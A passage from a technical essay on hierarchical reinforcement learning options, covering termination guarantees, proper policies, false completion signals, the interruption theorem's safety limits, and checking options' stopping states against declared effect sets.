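Let q be the probability that the number of boxes ever falls by one. Either the robot removes a box immediately, or a box arrives and the number then has to fall twice:

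q = 1/3 + (2/3) · q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller is again the true probability of termination. An option that starts with one box therefore runs forever half the time, and one that starts with ten boxes ends in only about one run in a thousand.

Harutyunyan and colleagues do not require a finite set of states. In a footnote, they argue that the stopping probabilities add up to one because the run is an infinite series of trials, one of which must succeed. This argument fails if the chance of success shrinks too fast. For example, suppose an option counts its steps and ends with probability 1/4 after the first step, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. Its termination probability β is above zero in every state, but it still runs forever with probability 1/2.

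### Certain to end, but with an infinite average running time

If boxes arrive and leave with equal probability, the number of boxes follows a *symmetric random walk*. The equation becomes q = 1/2 + (1/2) · q², whose only solution is 1, so the option is certain to end.

Its average running time is nevertheless infinite. Let m be the average number of steps until the number of boxes falls by one. The first step takes one unit of time, and half the time it adds a box, after which the number has to fall twice:

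m = 1 + (1/2) · 2m = 1 + m

No finite number satisfies this equation. Starting with one box, half of all runs end after a single step, but about 8% are still running after 100 steps and 0.8% after 10,000. These rare long runs make the average running time infinite. The option would meet the assumptions of a proof that requires only termination with probability 1, but not those of the average-reward proofs that require a finite average running time.

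The table shows how the option behaves when it starts with one box.

| Chance that a box arrives at each step | Probability that the option ends | Average running time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | infinite |
| 1/2 | 1 | infinite |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

A real loading bay has limited space. If it holds at most 50 boxes and no more can enter when it is full, the chain is finite and the option passes the test for all three arrival rates. With an arrival probability of 2/3, however, the option takes an average of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps to terminate from one box, or more than 100 million years at one step per second.

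### Proper policies

The term "proper" comes from research on *stochastic shortest path problems*. These are MDPs in which each step has a cost and the agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost. For an option, the terminal state is the artificial end state described earlier.

*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) gives the definition that Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis use for finite sets of states. A policy is proper if, for some number m, it has a positive probability of reaching the terminal state within m steps from every starting state. By the argument above, such a policy reaches the terminal state with probability one.

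This definition works poorly when there are infinitely many states. A robot needs at least k steps to clear k boxes, so no single m works for every starting state, even if boxes rarely arrive. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, instead calls a policy proper at a state if its expected cost and expected number of steps from there are both finite. By this definition, the loading-bay option is proper at every state when boxes arrive with probability 1/3. It is not when they arrive with probability 1/2, even though it is still certain to end. Bertsekas also mentions a stricter definition by James and Collins, which requires a single bound on the expected number of steps from all starting states. The option fails this definition even when the arrival probability is 1/3, because it needs three steps on average for each box in the bay at the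 start.

Some theorems require every policy to be proper, not just the one the agent uses. Hansen describes a way to test this in the finite case by looking for the policy with the longest expected running time. That time is finite if and only if every policy is proper. A policy that avoids the terminal state forever exists exactly when there is a set of non-terminal states where every state has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the set.

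This stricter test suits an option that is still learning, because its policy may change after the engineer has checked it. But many options will fail the test. For example, if the robot can choose to stand still in the middle of the floor, the option never ends under at least one policy. According to Hansen, it is often unrealistic to assume that all policies are proper.

### Learning only from runs that end

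Engineers often estimate an option's behaviour from data instead of calculating it from known probabilities. If the agent records a run only when the option ends, the data may contain no evidence of non-termination.

SMDP Q-learning, which Sutton and colleagues describe, works this way. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the value of starting option o in state s. When the option ends in s′ after k steps, the agent updates the estimate:

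Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [ r + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here r is the discounted reward collected during the run, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the options o′ that can start in s′. A run that never ends has no s′ and no k, so the agent never makes the update.

For the robot, every update comes from a run that ended at the door. If the agent also estimates the stopping distribution by counting where its runs end, it will estimate that 100% end at the door, instead of the true 97.8%. More data will not correct this error, because every run that would lower the estimate is missing from the data.

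The error also affects the estimated value. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door and −100 for its first collision, with no discounting and no rewards after either event. The true value of the crossing is 0.978 − 2.17, or about −1.2. SMDP Q-learning estimates it as 1 because it never records a collision. The robot would therefore choose the crossing over staying where it is, which is worth 0.

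A single robot that learns without a break completes about 45 crossings on average before it gets stuck and stops learning about the crossing. This would be easy to notice, but the error is harder to see if workers pull the robot out of the pocket and restart it, because the log then shows a long series of successful crossings.

The algorithm of Harutyunyan and colleagues has a similar weakness. It samples a run up to its final state and then updates the option's model, so a run that never ends contributes nothing to the model. They point out that the algorithm could instead update during a run, using its current estimates for later states, but only if those estimates are accurate.

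A simple check is to record when each option starts as well as when it ends. If 1,000 runs start but only 978 end, the other 22 may run forever, or some may just need more time. The engineer therefore also has to decide how long to wait, which amounts to setting a timeout.

### How discounting hides non-termination

Because a discounted model mixes slowness with non-termination, an engineer who calculates it exactly can still miss the problem. With γ = 0.9, the robot's multi-time model has only one nonzero entry for the start:

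p(door | start) = (0.9² · 0.90) / (1 − 0.9² · 0.08) ≈ 0.78

Another option always reaches the door, taking two steps in 62% of runs and three in the rest. It averages about 2.4 steps, and its entry is also about 0.78.

The difference appears as γ approaches 1:

| γ | Robot's crossing | Option that always ends after two or three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| 0.99 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
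| 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 1 |

In a finite chain, the engineer can simply solve the equations with γ = 1, as in the test.

Hansen describes a standard way to turn any discounted problem into a stochastic shortest path problem, which helps explain why discounting hides non-termination. At every step, the agent moves to the terminal state with probability 1 − γ, whatever action it takes, so every policy becomes proper. With γ = 0.9, every run in the converted problem has a 10% chance of ending at each step, although the actual robot in the pocket has no such chance.

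Discounting can also make an agent prefer not to finish. Suppose that each step of waiting gives a reward of −1 and finishing the task gives a one-time reward of −12. Without discounting, the total reward for waiting forever is −∞, so the agent finishes. With γ = 0.9, the total is only −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10, so the agent waits. Hansen warns of this effect in general. An option trained with discounted rewards may therefore never end, even if it would have learned to end without discounting.

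*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes another consequence. A taxi that collects a passenger ends up in the same place wherever it started, so without discounting, the model of where this subtask ends can ignore the taxi's starting position. Under discounting the model has to include that position, because a longer drive lowers the discounted probability of ending there.

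### Nested options in MAXQ

An option may call other options, and a child option that never ends can keep its parent from continuing. Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ is a useful example because it defines precisely when each level ends.

In Dietterich's main example, a taxi on a grid of 25 squares collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The whole task, Root, can call the subtasks Get and Put. Get calls Navigate to drive to the passenger and then uses the primitive action Pickup. Put calls Navigate to drive to the destination and then uses the primitive action Putdown. Navigate uses only the four moves north, south, east and west.

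The programmer gives each subtask a *termination predicate*, a rule that divides states into active and terminal ones. In option terms, β is 0 in active states and 1 in terminal states. The agent then learns the policy, so the predicate alone does not show whether the subtask will ever end.

While a child runs, its parent waits on the stack of running subtasks. Two versions of the same paper handle this stack differently:

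- In the 1999 preprint of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, the agent follows the rule described earlier, under which a looping child keeps its parent running.
- In the version of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* published in 2000, the agent tests every subtask on the stack after each primitive action. If several have ended, it takes the one closest to Root and stops it together with everything running below it. Control returns to the subtask that called it.

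Suppose the robot's crossing option is a child of the option "get the door open", and a worker opens the door while the robot is in the pocket. Under the published rule, the parent ends immediately and stops the crossing, so a higher level can choose an option that drives the robot out, but under the preprint's rule, the robot stays in the pocket.

The published rule does not help if the parent can finish only by choosing another action. Suppose the taxi has learned a faulty policy for Navigate and drives back and forth between two squares forever. Get ends only when the passenger is in the taxi, which requires Pickup. But Get cannot choose Pickup until Navigate ends, so neither ever ends.

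In the preprint's MAXQ learning algorithm, a parent updates its estimate of the remaining reward only when the child it called returns. If the child never returns, the parent never learns that calling it was a mistake, as in SMDP Q-learning. The child keeps learning while it loops, because it updates its own estimates after each primitive action. Exploration may therefore carry it out of the loop during training, and the loop may become permanent only when exploration stops.

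### Children that end and a parent that does not

A parent can also run forever even when all its children end quickly. In Dietterich's example from the preprint, a robot starts in the left of two rooms connected by two doors and has to reach a goal in the right room. One subtask ends when the robot leaves the left room. The other ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room, and the programmer counts either result as a success.

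The robot learns to end each subtask as quickly as possible. In most of the right room, it is closer to a door than to the goal, so it goes back to the left room. Root then calls the first subtask again, and the robot moves between the rooms forever. Dietterich fixes this by counting only the goal as a success in the right room, but notes that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

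An engineer therefore has to test every level. If a parent waits for each child to end by itself, the engineer can work upwards from the lowest level:

1. Calculate the stopping distribution of each child.
2. Build the parent's chain, with each call to a child as a single move to the child's stopping state.
3. If a child's stopping probabilities add up to less than one, send the rest to an extra state called "never returns", which the parent cannot leave.
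4. Run the test on this chain.

In the two-room example, this shows that Root moves between the rooms in a closed loop. For the robot, the extra state has probability 0.022 each time the parent calls the crossing.

This shortcut does not work under the published stack rule, because a parent can end while its child is still running. The engineer can instead include the stack's contents in the state, as Dietterich suggests. In MAXQ, a subtask cannot call itself, even indirectly, so the stack cannot grow without limit. With finitely many states and subtasks, the combined chain is finite and the ordinary test applies.

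### What the MAXQ convergence theorem requires

Dietterich proves that the MAXQ learning algorithm converges to a policy in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of its child subtasks. The theorem requires either discounted rewards or an episodic task in which all deterministic policies are proper. Dietterich calls a policy proper if it has a nonzero probability of reaching the task's terminal state from every state, which matches the definition above when the set of states is finite.

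The taxi task does not meet this condition. A taxi that always drives north reaches the wall at the top of the grid and stays there, so it never delivers the passenger. The task is also undiscounted, so neither case of the theorem covers it. The algorithm still learned the task well in experiments. In the published version, Dietterich writes that the condition can probably be relaxed, but that he has not verified this formally.

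Results for planning with a known model make this plausible. Hansen reports that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that two standard planning methods converge if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite cost from some state. The taxi task meets both conditions, because the taxi can deliver the passenger and each step adds 1 to the cost until it does. However, these proofs do not cover the MAXQ learning algorithm.

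Requiring all policies to be proper ensures that the whole task ends, but not that each subtask reaches one of its own terminal states. Suppose the taxi's episode had a 1% chance of ending at every step, whatever the taxi did. Every policy would be proper, but a faulty Navigate could still drive back and forth until the episode ended, without ever reaching the passenger.

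## Options that stop too early

An option that is certain to end may still end before it has done its work. The test for traps does not detect this, because raising β in any state only makes the test easier to pass. An option may stop early for three reasons:

- A *false completion signal* ends the option although its work is unfinished.
- The higher level *interrupts* the option because another one now has a higher estimated value.
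- The *episode ends*, which ends every running option.

### False completion signals

Take the faulty sensor described earlier, which reports the door on 5% of the warehouse robot's arrivals in the middle and so ends the crossing there. Let d be the probability that a crossing from the start stops at the door. The robot has to get past the middle without a false signal, and then it either reaches the door or slips back and tries again:

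d = 0.95 · (0.90 + 0.08 · d), so d = 0.855 / 0.924 ≈ 0.925

Similar equations give the other outcomes:

| Outcome of a crossing | No false signals | 5% false signals in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the door | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| Stops in the middle | 0 | 0.054 |
| Stays in the pocket forever | 0.022 | 0.021 |

The probability that the option ends rises from 0.978 to 0.979, because a robot that stops in the middle cannot roll into the pocket. An engineer who checks only for termination would see this small improvement and miss that 5.4% of crossings now stop in a state that the high-level model does not contain.

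A longer option gives its termination detector more chances to stop it early by mistake. If each check has an independent probability ε of a false signal, the probability of no false signal in n checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, about 1% of runs stop early when the option needs 10 checks, 10% when it needs 100 and 63% when it needs 1,000. A robot that checks 20 times a second makes 600 checks in half a minute, so it would stop early in about 45% of runs. To keep this below 1%, ε would have to be under about 0.000017.

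Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-MLT*, measured such errors on a robot that handles blood samples. Each step of the work, such as grasping a tube or removing its cap, is in effect an option. A learned monitor watches the cameras and decides when the step is complete. To test it separately from the robot's movements, they replayed 50 recorded workflows containing 335 switches between steps:

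| Monitor | Early switches | Late or missed switches | Workflows with every switch on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vision-language model, not trained for the task | 220 | 19 | 10 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, 1 image | 148 | 15 | 18 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, 2 images | 14 | 4 | 34 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, 6 images | 0 | 2 | 48 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, 8 images | 0 | 26 | 32 of 50 |

A nearly complete step can look the same in a single image as one that has just finished. A longer history removes the early switches, but one that is too long delays the correct ones. The two-image monitor makes about 95% of its switches on time, yet only 68% of its workflows are free of errors, because each workflow has six or seven switches. On the real robot, using one image instead of six cut the success rate from 82% to 52% for blood gas analysis and from 70% to 56% for sorting tubes.

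Replaying a recording cannot show how a real switch changes what the agent does and sees next. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (Sano and Itoga, 2026) therefore tests completion detectors both on recordings and in live runs, using an agent that carries out pairs of tasks in Minecraft. On the recordings, false completions ranged from 36% of episodes with a simple done-or-not-done detector to 13% with the paper's own method. In live runs, a switch counted as premature if it came more than a second before the first task succeeded. An agent that divided its time equally between the tasks switched prematurely in 4.9% of episodes and too late in 92.5%. With one of the paper's detectors, it switched prematurely in 12.9% and too late in 4.5%. Premature switches more than doubled, but the success rate for both tasks together rose from 6.3% to 10.4%.

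An early stop often becomes visible only when the next option fails. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a household robot whose completion check ended "move to the trash can" while the can was slightly out of reach. The robot then tried to grasp the can until it ran out of retries. False completions were rarer in this system than missed ones, but they did much more harm because every later step depended on the mistake. In simulation, the robot's moving skill succeeds 100% of the time and its picking-up skill 89%, so an early stop like this one probably appears in the results as a failed grasp. The classifier in *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that need memory, made a similar error when it classified a failed button press as complete.

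One remedy is to end an option only after several completion signals in a row. Zeng and colleagues require two. The warehouse robot never spends two steps in a row in the middle, so this rule would prevent every false stop there. But the robot would usually have to wait at the door for a second signal, so its policy would need an action for that state. Termination would also depend on the previous signal, which the engineer would have to add to the state before running the test for traps. If errors tend to persist from one check to the next, a second signal adds less protection than it would if errors were independent. Errors may persist in this way in the six-image monitor, because consecutive checks share five of their six images.

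### The interruption theorem

An option may stop early because of a false termination signal, but the higher level may also end it deliberately. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s under a fixed policy over options. Let Q(s, o) be the expected discounted reward if the agent first runs option o to its end and then follows the same policy. If option o is running in s and Q(s, o) < V(s), the agent can expect more reward by dropping o and choosing again.

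Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting options in states where Q(s, o) < V(s) never lowers the expected reward from any state, and raises it from any state where the agent might reach an interruption. They replace each option with a version that has the same initiation set and intra-option policy but a new termination function β′, which may be set to 1 in those states and equals β everywhere else. The policy over options chooses the new versions with the same probabilities as the old ones. For options with memory, the history since the option started takes the place of the state.

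The proof changes one option at a time:

1. Suppose the agent runs the new version of its first option and the old versions of all later ones.
2. If the run never reaches an interruption, it unfolds exactly as before and with the same probability.
3. If it does reach one, the agent now expects V(s) from there on. With the old option, it would have expected V(s) only if the option happened to end there anyway, and the smaller Q(s, o) otherwise. The change therefore cannot lower the expected reward.
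4. The same argument applies to the second option, then the third, and so on. In the limit, the agent uses only the new versions.

In one illustration, an agent crosses a plane in steps of length 0.01, using options that each travel to one of seven landmarks. It takes 600 steps to reach the goal if it visits every landmark on its route, and 474 if it may interrupt an option to cut the corners. The best possible route takes 425. In another illustration, the agent moves a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1, and another takes it from any position beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. The trip takes 210 steps if the mass has to stop at 1 before the second option starts, and 121 if the second option can take over while the mass is still moving.

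The improvement takes little computation, because a planner has usually calculated the values already. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends the theorem to average reward. An agent can check for interruptions only every k steps, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes. If k is greater than 1, the state has to include a counter for the steps left until the next check.

### Why interruption does not protect safety

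In the mass example, the first option is supposed to end with the mass at rest at position 1. If a worker attached a load there, the plan would depend on the mass stopping. The interrupted option no longer stops the mass at 1, so the plan would be unsafe even though the theorem still holds.

The warehouse robot shows what can happen to the numbers. Suppose reaching the door earns 10, a collision costs 100, and there is no discounting. From the middle, continuing the crossing is worth 0.978 · 10 − 0.022 · 100, or about 7.6. Suppose the robot could instead start an option called "go to the charger" from the middle. It earns 15 with probability 0.95, and otherwise a forklift hits the robot on the way. This option is worth 0.95 · 15 − 0.05 · 100 = 9.25, so the higher level interrupts the crossing:

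| | Crossing without interruption | Crossing with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward from the start | 7.6 | 9.25 |
| Probability of a collision | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the crossing ends | 0.978 | 1 |
| Probability that the crossing stops at the door | 0.978 | 0 |

The robot passes through the middle on every crossing, so "cross to the door" now always stops there and never reaches the door. It has become a proper option, and the expected reward has risen, as the theorem guarantees, but the risk of a collision has more than doubled. The method of Neary and colleagues gave the old crossing a 0.972 probability of reaching the door within four steps, compared with 0 for the new one.

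An interrupted option is a new option, even if it keeps its name. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014) point out in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* that changing an option also creates a new semi-Markov decision process. Any guarantee that relied on the old stopping distribution must therefore be proved again for the new one.

Applying the same proof to harm instead of reward can prevent part of this problem. Suppose the agent also knows the expected number of collisions from each state, and interrupts an option only if switching does not increase that number. By the argument above, interruption then cannot increase the expected number of collisions. This rule would block the switch to the charger, but the agent could still change where its options stop. The guarantees for both collisions and reward also require correct values, so they do not hold for learned estimates.

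### Interrupting less often

Sutton and colleagues analyse a single round of interruption. Mankowitz and colleagues repeat it, recalculating the values and changing the options until nothing improves. They prove that this finds the best options that can be made by stopping the original ones earlier. But the options tend to become shorter and shorter, because an agent that can switch at every step can follow the best route more closely. Trained termination functions can drift towards 1 for a related reason.

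To keep options longer, they interrupt only when the gain exceeds a penalty ρ(t):

Q(s, o) < V(s) − ρ(t)

The penalty never grows with t, the number of steps since the option started, so an option that has just started is at least as hard to interrupt as one that has been running for a while. The penalty applies only where the previous version of the option would have continued. Without this condition, the procedure could alternate between two sets of options forever. With a penalty, convergence is proved only to a local optimum.

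The experiments start with options that never end. In one, four bus routes run north, south, east and west across a grid, with no stops. Interrupting the options creates the stops passengers need to change routes and reach a shopping centre. With a constant penalty of 0.05, the route is still optimal but has fewer stops. In a second task, the agent decides when to restock a warehouse. Larger penalties make the options last longer but lower the reward.

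Later work uses interruption in other ways. *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* (2016) uses the penalised rule to learn where one option should take over from another. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* avoids the time penalty by letting an agent learn about one termination function while it acts with another. A safety argument must use the function the agent acts with, since that is the one that ends its options. *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination* (2019) studies agents that have to anticipate one another's plans. Agents that always switched to whichever option looked best did much worse when catching their prey required commitment.

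A penalty reduces the number of new stopping states an engineer has to check for safety, but it does not rule out any particular state. Switching to the charger gains the robot about 1.6, so a penalty of 2 would prevent the switch, while a penalty of 1 would not. The designer has to forbid interruption in the middle to rule out a stop there.

### When the episode ends

If a training episode has a fixed length and the robot starts a crossing on the last step, the episode ends before the robot finishes crossing. The episode's time limit causes this stop, not the detector or the higher level, so it will not occur in a warehouse where the robot runs continuously.

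When something outside an option, such as a time limit, cuts it off, counting that stop as the option's own termination gives the wrong stopping distribution. Deleting the cut-off runs can be worse, for example in SMDP Q-learning, because the data would then lack every run that got stuck. It is better to keep these runs and mark them as cut off.

The event that ends an episode may itself be the harm. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) uses a driving benchmark in which a collision ends the episode. An option that causes a crash in this benchmark always ends, so a log that records only whether each option ended would make it look reliable.

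### Endless hand-backs

As in Dietterich's two-room example, an agent can alternate between two options forever even though each one ends properly. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as a choice between a task option and a recovery option. The task option may start when no safety constraint is violated, and ends when one is. The recovery option starts when a constraint is violated and ends when none is. Each option therefore ends where the other can start. Zhou and colleagues report no endless loops in their experiments, but nothing in this structure prevents them.

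Suppose a forklift is parked near the middle of the warehouse floor, and a safety rule ends the crossing whenever the robot gets that close to a forklift. A second option, "back away", returns the robot to the start. The robot repeatedly moves to the middle and backs away, and never reaches the door. Each option ends after one step with probability one, in a state that its designer could reasonably declare as a termination state, and nothing hits the robot. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this kind of situation a livelock, in which the agents remain active but make no effective progress.

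If an implementation tests β before the first step, two options that each end where the other starts can pass control back and forth without the robot moving.

A high-level model that lists only the possible stopping states will not reveal the loop. It shows that the crossing may stop in the middle or at the door, so a plan that keeps trying seems bound to succeed. Adding probabilities is not enough either. If forklifts are near the middle half the time, and the model treats each attempt as independent, it predicts that only one robot in a thousand will fail ten times in a row. But a parked forklift makes every attempt fail. The model has to record:

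- the stopping distribution of each option from each start;
- the option that the higher level chooses next;
- any lasting condition that affects where an option stops, such as the parked forklift.

The engineer can then test this model for traps, with the door as the terminal state. When the forklift is parked, the start and the middle form a closed set.

Interrupting options based on correct values cannot create such a loop if the only reward is for reaching the goal. A policy that loops forever has a value of 0, and the interruption theorem guarantees that interruption cannot reduce a positive value to 0. This guarantee does not hold when the value estimates are wrong or constantly changing.

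To prevent rapid hand-backs, designers often make switching harder. The planner in *ManiUnit* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, lowers its confidence threshold once a skill is running and allows a grace period before taking control back. Zeng and colleagues pause their monitor for ten control steps, or half a second, after each switch. These measures help when a noisy signal causes the switching, but they only slow the loop when the cause is an obstacle such as a parked forklift. The agent then has to detect that it is making no progress and try something else.

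### Checks for early stops

Sano and Itoga recommend logs that people can audit for any safety-critical system that switches tasks by itself. For each run of an option, the log should contain the starting state, the stopping state, the number of steps and the cause of the stop.

Comparing each stopping state with the declared effect set can reveal options that stop too early, but the log of stopping states needs a source other than the completion detector. If a faulty sensor reports that the robot is at the door when it is only partway there, a log that uses the same sensor will contain the same error. An overhead camera or the distance travelled by the wheels would reveal it.

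*Comparing each duration with the shortest possible one can reveal false stops.* The robot needs at least two steps to reach the door, so a crossing that ends after one step must have stopped early, whatever the sensor reports. This check catches about 92% of the false stops in the example. It misses the rest because the robot has slipped back at least once, so the crossing lasts three steps or more. *Grana* (2026), a system that estimates a robot's progress from camera images, has a similar check. It calls in a planner if the robot skips ahead, for instance by reaching for a drill before mounting a wheel, or if progress stalls. Checking for stalls would also expose an endless hand-back.

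The options should be verified again after any change to β, and such changes are easy to miss. A new camera or a different threshold can alter where an option stops. Zeng and colleagues have to retrain their monitor to teach the robot a new operation, and because all the operations share one monitor, this may also change when the old ones stop. Under interruption, β′ depends on the estimated values, so every learning update can change it. Adding an option can raise V(s) and make all the others stop earlier. An engineer who wants a lasting guarantee has to freeze the values and the set of options, or restrict interruption to states that the proof already covers.

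These checks find stops that differ from the model's predictions. The next option may also fail for subtler reasons, because it starts in whatever state the previous option left. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) notes that, for this reason, skills that work reliably alone can fail badly when chained.

### When stopping is dangerous

After an option ends, the machine follows its controller's default behavior until another option starts, so it may keep moving. The laboratory arm of Zeng and colleagues holds its position while the planner revises the plan. That suits an arm over a bench, but a car halfway through a turn across oncoming traffic cannot safely hold its position.

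Zhou and colleagues give the example of two cars that have to pass through a narrow corridor, where entering is riskier than giving way. Suppose an option called "drive through the corridor" ends whenever the estimated risk of a collision is too high. The risk may be highest when both cars are inside, so the option would end when the car has the fewest safe choices. A recovery option must then take over in a state that may have been rare in its training. It may also avoid one danger but create another. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, some recovery policies avoided obstacles by collapsing in front of them.

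One solution is to set β to 0 inside the corridor and forbid interruption there, so that the car commits to the manoeuvre once it enters. But if the other car blocks the way, the option may never end. The intra-option policy therefore needs a way to back out, with both the entrance and the exit as stopping states. At least one safe option must be available wherever this one may end.

The designer cannot choose where every stop happens. A detector can fail or a timeout can expire inside the corridor, so the car also needs a fallback that is safe from every point along the way.

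## Checking that an option stops where its declared effects say

An option that always ends by its own rule can still end in a state that the next option cannot handle. Suppose someone closes off the pocket, so every crossing by the warehouse robot ends at the door. The high-level model treats the door as a single state, but on the real floor it is a small area, and the robot may stop in the left or right half. Whether the difference matters depends on what the robot does next.

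### The image test

In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) asked what an agent must know about its options to judge whether a plan is feasible. A plan is a fixed sequence of options, which the agent may begin from any state in a set Z. It is feasible if the agent can start every option in the sequence with probability 1.

The answer uses the *image* of an option o from a set of states X, which contains every state where o may stop after starting in X:

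Im(X, o) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X }

To test a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, the agent works forwards:

1. Check that Z lies inside the initiation set of o₁.
2. Compute Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁) and check that it lies inside the initiation set of o₂.
3. Compute Z₂ = Im(Z₁, o₂), and continue in the same way up to the last option.

A run can leave the agent unable to start the next option if and only if a check fails. The goal counts as a final option that can start only in goal states, so the same test shows whether the plan reaches the goal. Symbols (names for sets of states) for the initiation sets and the images are therefore sufficient for planning with the given options.

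The sets are also necessary, because any other correct test must give the same answers. Konidaris and colleagues concede that a shortcut may work in a particular environment. For example, if every option happened to set a row of bits showing which options can start next, the agent could read the bits and ignore the sets. But for any such shortcut, somebody could construct an environment where it gives a wrong answer. Checking only an option's typical stopping state is one such shortcut.

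### Subgoal options and the plan graph

Images can be arbitrarily complicated. If an option sends each start to its own unrelated stopping state, the agent can do no better than list every pair. The problem becomes manageable for a *subgoal option*, whose stopping states do not depend on where it started. One effect set then replaces all the images. In their 2018 paper, Konidaris and colleagues define two versions of this condition:

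- Under the *strong subgoal condition*, the image from any set of starts equals the effect set.
- Under the *weak subgoal condition*, the image may be smaller, but using the effect set in its place never changes whether it fits inside an initiation set.

In a simulated playroom, one option moves a hand to within 0.05 units of a red button. The hand's exact stopping point depends on the direction it came from, so the strong condition fails. The weak condition holds because the agent can press the button from any of these points.

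Under the weak condition, the agent can plan with the plan graph described earlier. An edge requires one option's whole effect set to lie inside the next one's initiation set. If the robot's crossing could stop anywhere in the door area and the next option could start only in the left half, the graph would have no edge between them, even though the two sets overlap. Building the graph for n options takes only about n² comparisons, but the agent can plan only for goals that contain an option's whole effect set. No path in the robot's graph could guarantee that it ends up in the left half of the door area.

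When an option fails the weak condition, using its exact effect set is still cautious. This set contains every image, so every edge in the graph is real, but the graph may lack edges that the agent could safely use from some starts. A declared effect set that is too small adds false edges. The 2014 paper describes this risk in an earlier method by Huber, which represents the world by whether each controller can run, is running or has completed. If a grasp can finish in two configurations and the next controller can start from only one of them, the method may misjudge whether a plan is feasible.

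Many options change only part of the state. A robot that picks up one box leaves the others where they are. Konidaris and colleagues give such an option a *mask*, a list of the variables it changes. To compute the image, the agent forgets what it knew about the variables in the mask, keeps what it knew about the rest, and adds the option's effects. The mask is therefore part of the prediction of where the option stops. If the robot's crossing drains the battery but its mask lists only the robot's position, a model that starts with a full battery will still predict a full battery after ten crossings.

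### Splitting an initiation set

Konidaris and colleagues give the example of an option called "walk through the door you are facing". It leads to a different room from each door, so its effect set includes all of these rooms, and few other options can start in every one of them. The repair is to split the initiation set into one part for each door and treat each part as a separate option. For an option o, a partition C works if

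P(s′ | s, o) = P(s′ | o, C(s))

Once the agent knows which part a start state belongs to, knowing the exact state doesn't help it predict where the option will stop. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) requires this only approximately.

An agent can look for a partition in its own data. In the Treasure Game, a maze with ladders, doors and a key, Konidaris and colleagues had an agent run its nine options 4,000 times in total. For each option, the agent grouped the runs by which variables changed, and then by where they stopped. It merged two groups when their starts overlapped, because the same start could then lead to either outcome. This produced 39 separate options.

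Merging matters because the same start state can lead to different outcomes by chance. When the agent jumps left from a certain block, it lands on a ledge with probability 0.53 and falls to the floor with probability 0.47. Splitting the start states cannot separate these outcomes, so the model has to include both with their probabilities.

The engineer must also split the starting states using information that the agent has when it plans. If the robot's stopping place depends on wheel wear and no sensor measures it, the engineer cannot split the starting states by wear. The same problem arose in an experiment in which a physical robot moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A closed cupboard door hid the bottle from the camera, so Konidaris and colleagues filled in the hidden areas from earlier images.

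When the agent built by James and colleagues moves to a new task, it keeps what it has learned about each option's preconditions and effects and relearns only how the partitions fit that task. In Minecraft, for instance, it can reuse its model of breaking a gold block but has to relearn the locations where the model applies. Evidence about a crossing in one warehouse may likewise be useful in another, but the partition that made the crossing's stopping states predictable needs to be checked again.

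### When the sets are learned

A containment test treats the effect set and the initiation set as exact, but learned sets are approximate. For the playroom, Konidaris and colleagues trained decision trees on 5,000 positive and negative examples for each option. The agent can press the green button with its hand up to 0.05 units away, but one learned boundary was about 0.046. The option that moves the hand there can stop 0.05 units away, so its effect set does not fit inside the learned initiation set, and the agent rejects a plan that works. An overestimate of the boundary would make it accept a plan that fails.

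A classifier can also predict well and still describe the effects wrongly. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a simulated robot that touches light bulbs. One option switches on bulbs 1 and 2 together. The decision tree could recognise from bulb 1 alone that the option had finished, so it left out bulb 2. The procedure had identified bulb 2 as changed by the option but found no new value for it, so it recorded that the option switches bulb 2 off.

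Oddi and colleagues corrected this by recording the range of values each changed variable took in successful runs. But such a range covers only stops that have already occurred. They also used data from a skill only after it had stopped failing. This suits their deterministic environment, but it would remove the most important runs of an option that sometimes stops elsewhere.

Probability distributions can represent some of this uncertainty. In the 2018 paper, a classifier gives the probability that a state s lies in the initiation set I₂ of the next option, and a density Z₁ describes where the previous option stops. The probability that the next option can start is then

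∫ P(s ∈ I₂) · Z₁(s) ds

Multiplying these probabilities along a plan gives the probability that the agent can start every option in it. The strong subgoal condition now requires an option to have the same distribution of stopping states wherever it starts. The weak condition requires only that the probability of being able to start each possible next option is the same wherever the current option started.

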